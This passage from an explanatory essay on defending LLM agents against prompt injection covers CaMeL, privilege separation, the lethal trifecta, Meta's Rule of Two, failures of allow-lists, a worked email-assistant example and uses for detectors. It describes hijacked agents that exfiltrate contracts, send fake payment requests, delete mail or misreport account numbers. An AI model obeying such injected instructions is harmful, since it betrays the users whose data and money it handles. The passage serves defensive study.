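*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) is about adapting CaMeL for use in companies, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) is about testing defences outside the model against attackers who adapt. Red Hat describes a simpler related design, Type-Directed Privilege Separation, in which an agent without privileges reads the risky text and passes on only structured data of approved types, such as dates or amounts. Free text never reaches the privileged agent, so an attacker has almost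 no way to send it instructions. In benchmarks, this greatly reduces successful attacks, but agents sometimes do worse at their tasks because the conversion removes context. Developers also have to build the separation into each application.

A Sophos employee wrote in SC Media in 2026 that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. Sophos sells security products, so it has an interest in presenting agents as unprotected, but the claim names specific products whose developers could correct it if it were wrong. For now, a company that wants CaMeL's guarantees would probably have to build the system itself.

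### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A developer can also keep an ordinary agent and remove one of the abilities that an attack needs. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, applies this to the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. External communication includes email, but a link or an image can also carry data out, as in EchoLeak. Users can create the combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers. One tool for the code-hosting service GitHub had all three properties by itself.

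Willison considers external communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI restricts it in Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to ChatGPT users in June 2026. The mode limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker, and Willison liked that no AI system makes the decision. OpenAI says injected text can still reach the model and make an answer wrong. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode isn't meant for everyone because it reduces what ChatGPT can do. Willison inferred that the default settings don't robustly protect users from a determined data thief.

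Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to process untrustworthy inputs, access private data and change state or communicate externally should have a person supervise it, or some other reliable check. Meta uses the example of a mail assistant to show the effect of restricting each of these. Without untrustworthy inputs, the assistant can process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so it couldn't summarise a new supplier's invoice. Without private data, it is safe but of little use for handling a real inbox. The third option is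 to let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. That seems the most practical choice for most offices, although it depends on how reliable the list of trusted recipients is and how carefully the person checks drafts.

An agent can also change its combination of properties partway through a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because an injection from the web may still be in the model's input.

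Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as theft. He later added a correction, also posted on Hacker News (simonw, 2025), that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as safe, though this combination can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that replies to public comments on a company's website may have no access to confidential data, but an attacker who hijacked it could still post fraudulent links in the company's name.

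Fogel raised the same objection in 2026, calling the two frameworks useful for limiting damage but not complete defences. He said research had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. Meta partly concedes this in its caveats. The rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences, and Meta says it doesn't cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

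Fogel also objected to allow-lists, the lists of approved commands or addresses that developers often use to restrict an agent. In some attacks, he said, the list helped the attacker because it had already approved the commands the attacker needed. Lists of approved websites have failed in a similar way. In January 2026, researchers leaked files from Anthropic's Claude Cowork through an approved Anthropic-owned domain, because the list did not restrict which account could receive the files. Antigravity's default list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests, and a list at Salesforce still contained an expired domain, which researchers then registered.

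Allow-lists are still useful despite these failures, because each failure had a specific cause that a developer could remove. For instance, Claude's tool for opening web pages could open addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. A researcher used the permission for linked pages to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed that permission, which closed the route whatever wording an attacker might use. Broad entries are the most dangerous. Claude Code's auto mode suspends any user rule that it recognises as allowing practically any command, because otherwise the most damaging commands would skip the check.

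### Five hijacked runs

The mail assistant can be used to compare the controls. Suppose attackers send it 1,000 emails with hidden instructions. The detector misses 5 percent of them, which leaves 50, and the model obeys 10 percent of those 50. The result is five hijacked runs. All these figures are assumptions, including the even spread of goals among the five attackers:

- The first wants the assistant to email a confidential contract to an outside address.
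- The second wants the same contract, sent through the assistant's web tool.
- The third wants a fake payment request sent to the user's colleague.
- The fourth wants a supplier's earlier emails deleted.
- The fifth wants the summary to give a false bank account number.

The table shows what would happen if the company added one control at a time.

| Control | Effect | Runs that still succeed |
|---|---|---|
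| Authentication | None, because a genuine user started every run | 5 |
| File credential that opens only the invoices folder | Neither thief gets the contract, though both could take invoices | 3 |
| Sandbox that can reach only the mail server | Stops the web request | 4 |
| No tools for sending or deleting during a summary | Stops the emailed contract, the fake request and the deletion | 2 |
| Approval before sending or deleting | Stops the same three if the user reads each request | 2 to 5 |
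| A plan made from the request alone, as in CaMeL | Stops everything except the false summary | 1 |

Using the sandbox and removing two tools would together stop four of the five runs, and neither requires a new kind of agent. The user would lose little here, because summarising invoices doesn't involve sending, deleting or browsing.

No control in the table stops the false summary, because the attack only requires the assistant to read the invoice and write to the user, which it has to do anyway. A criminal could even send an invoice with a false account number in plain view and no hidden instructions, and the assistant would summarise it accurately. The company needs a check outside the assistant, such as comparing the account number with the one on file for that supplier, or calling the supplier on a known phone number.

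The detector reduces false summaries. If the model would also have obeyed 10 percent of the blocked emails, there would be 100 hijacked runs without a detector, 20 for each goal. In the table below, the design controls are the sandbox and the removal of the tools for sending and deleting.

| | Harmful runs without the detector | Harmful runs with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Without design controls | 100 | 5 |
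| With design controls | 20 | 1 |

The detector appears to contribute more than the design controls, but only while attackers don't adapt to it. If they reworded their emails until the detector missed all of them, the second column would rise to match the first. The design controls would still stop four fifths of the runs, because they don't depend on wording. But if attackers learned about these controls and all switched to false summaries, the controls would stop nothing. The two kinds of defence fail for different reasons, which is a better argument for using both than the low number in the corner of the table.

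The detector also makes user approval more workable. Without it, the 100 hijacked runs would produce 60 harmful requests to send or delete something. If users refused these at the same rate as the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, they would approve about 52 of the 60. With the detector, there would be three harmful requests, and users would approve two or three of them.

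### Limiting the damage or relying on detection

Security specialists disagree about how much to rely on each defence. Some advise developers to assume that injections will succeed and to limit the damage. David C wants developers to focus on safeguards that don't involve a language model, instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He suggests judging an application by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. In an SC Media article, a Sophos employee compares this approach to a change in company security about a decade ago, when specialists stopped trying to prevent every malware infection and began planning for some to succeed.

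The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommend that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and that they use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since a simpler process, or none, may carry less risk. Fogel, speaking as a researcher and not presenting official OWASP policy, also urged companies to move from prevention alone towards limiting what a hijacked agent can do.

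Others argue that tight limits remove the reason for having an agent. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Even people who favour strict limits accept part of this argument. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes eleven researchers who say their secure designs work by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The Sophos employee says pilot projects fail when companies constrain agents so much that they become ineffective.

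This position has become stronger as models have improved. Its best evidence is probably the commissioned test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode, though no one had adapted those attacks to the models or the defence. Willison still worries that a coding agent might install a harmful software package because documentation presents installing it as a normal part of running the tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise this attack, since installing packages is routine.

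Much of the disagreement comes from people having different applications in mind. Where a developer can list the necessary actions in advance, strict limits take away little useful functionality. An assistant that summarises invoices, translates documents or screens CVs never needs to send a file to a stranger, so there is no good reason to allow it to and rely on a detector to prevent misuse. A web research assistant may need to visit addresses the developer can't predict, but Meta's version runs in a sandboxed browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts.

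It is harder to restrict which actions a coding agent can take, because fixing a bug can require almost any command. However, a developer can often make the worst outcome tolerable by giving the agent only a copy of the project, test data, and credentials that don't work elsewhere. Detection and a model that resists injection are then a reasonable way to handle the remaining risk. If the same agent has access to a company's live customer database, a missed attack could do much more harm, even if the detection rate is identical.

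The most difficult applications need open-ended actions, private data and text from strangers at the same time. Examples are an assistant that handles a law firm's correspondence and an agent that pays bills from an inbox. A detector that misses one attack in a thousand may not be good enough for either, and limits that make them safe would remove much of their value. Meta's solution for its travel assistant, which has a similar combination, is to ask the user to confirm every booking and payment. That works for a few large decisions a day but not for hundreds of small ones, or for an agent that runs in the background. Meta hopes that oversight agents and tools such as LlamaFirewall will eventually be able to supervise such cases. Safety would then depend on a detector again, and Meta presents this as a subject for research, not a solution companies can use today.

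### Uses for a detector behind other controls

A company that assumes some injections will succeed still has reasons to run a detector. The first is to filter out common attacks. Red Hat compares prompt injection filters to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on websites. Such a firewall can protect an old application that nobody can properly repair, but it doesn't make the application secure. A small, fast detector is usually enough to catch common attacks, and Help Net Security recommends one partly because engineering teams worry about delays. Red Hat warns that a small model may fail to decode a disguised instruction that the larger main model can follow.

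An application can also use a detector to decide when to apply stricter limits. If the detector flags an invoice, the application could summarise that invoice in a separate session that can't access files or send anything. The user still gets a summary when the flag is wrong, so the developer can set a lower threshold than for blocking. This wouldn't prevent a false summary, but the application could label it as coming from a suspicious email, which might prompt the user to check the account number before paying.

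Alerts are useful if a person or an automated system can respond in time. Fogel said attacks on agents can unfold in minutes or hours, and called for monitoring and automatic containment that work as fast as the agents do. For example, an application might revoke an agent's credentials after a flagged email and an unusual tool call in the same session. Either signal alone would often be a false alarm, but the combination is less likely to be one.

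Detectors can also help after an attack. Because a hijacked agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit log may look normal. David C recommends keeping enough information to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model received and wrote. If the company has stored the detector's score for each email, investigators can start with the highest-scoring emails that the agent read before the harmful action. When researchers discover a new kind of attack, the company can run an updated detector over its stored mail to look for earlier victims. Speed matters less here, and a false alarm takes some of an investigator's time but doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

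The search should include the agent's memory, the notes some agents keep between sessions. The Sophos employee warns that a malicious entry there loads again in every session, so deleting the original email doesn't end the attack. He recommends logging each change to the memory as a security event, which would give investigators a date from which to check the agent's actions.
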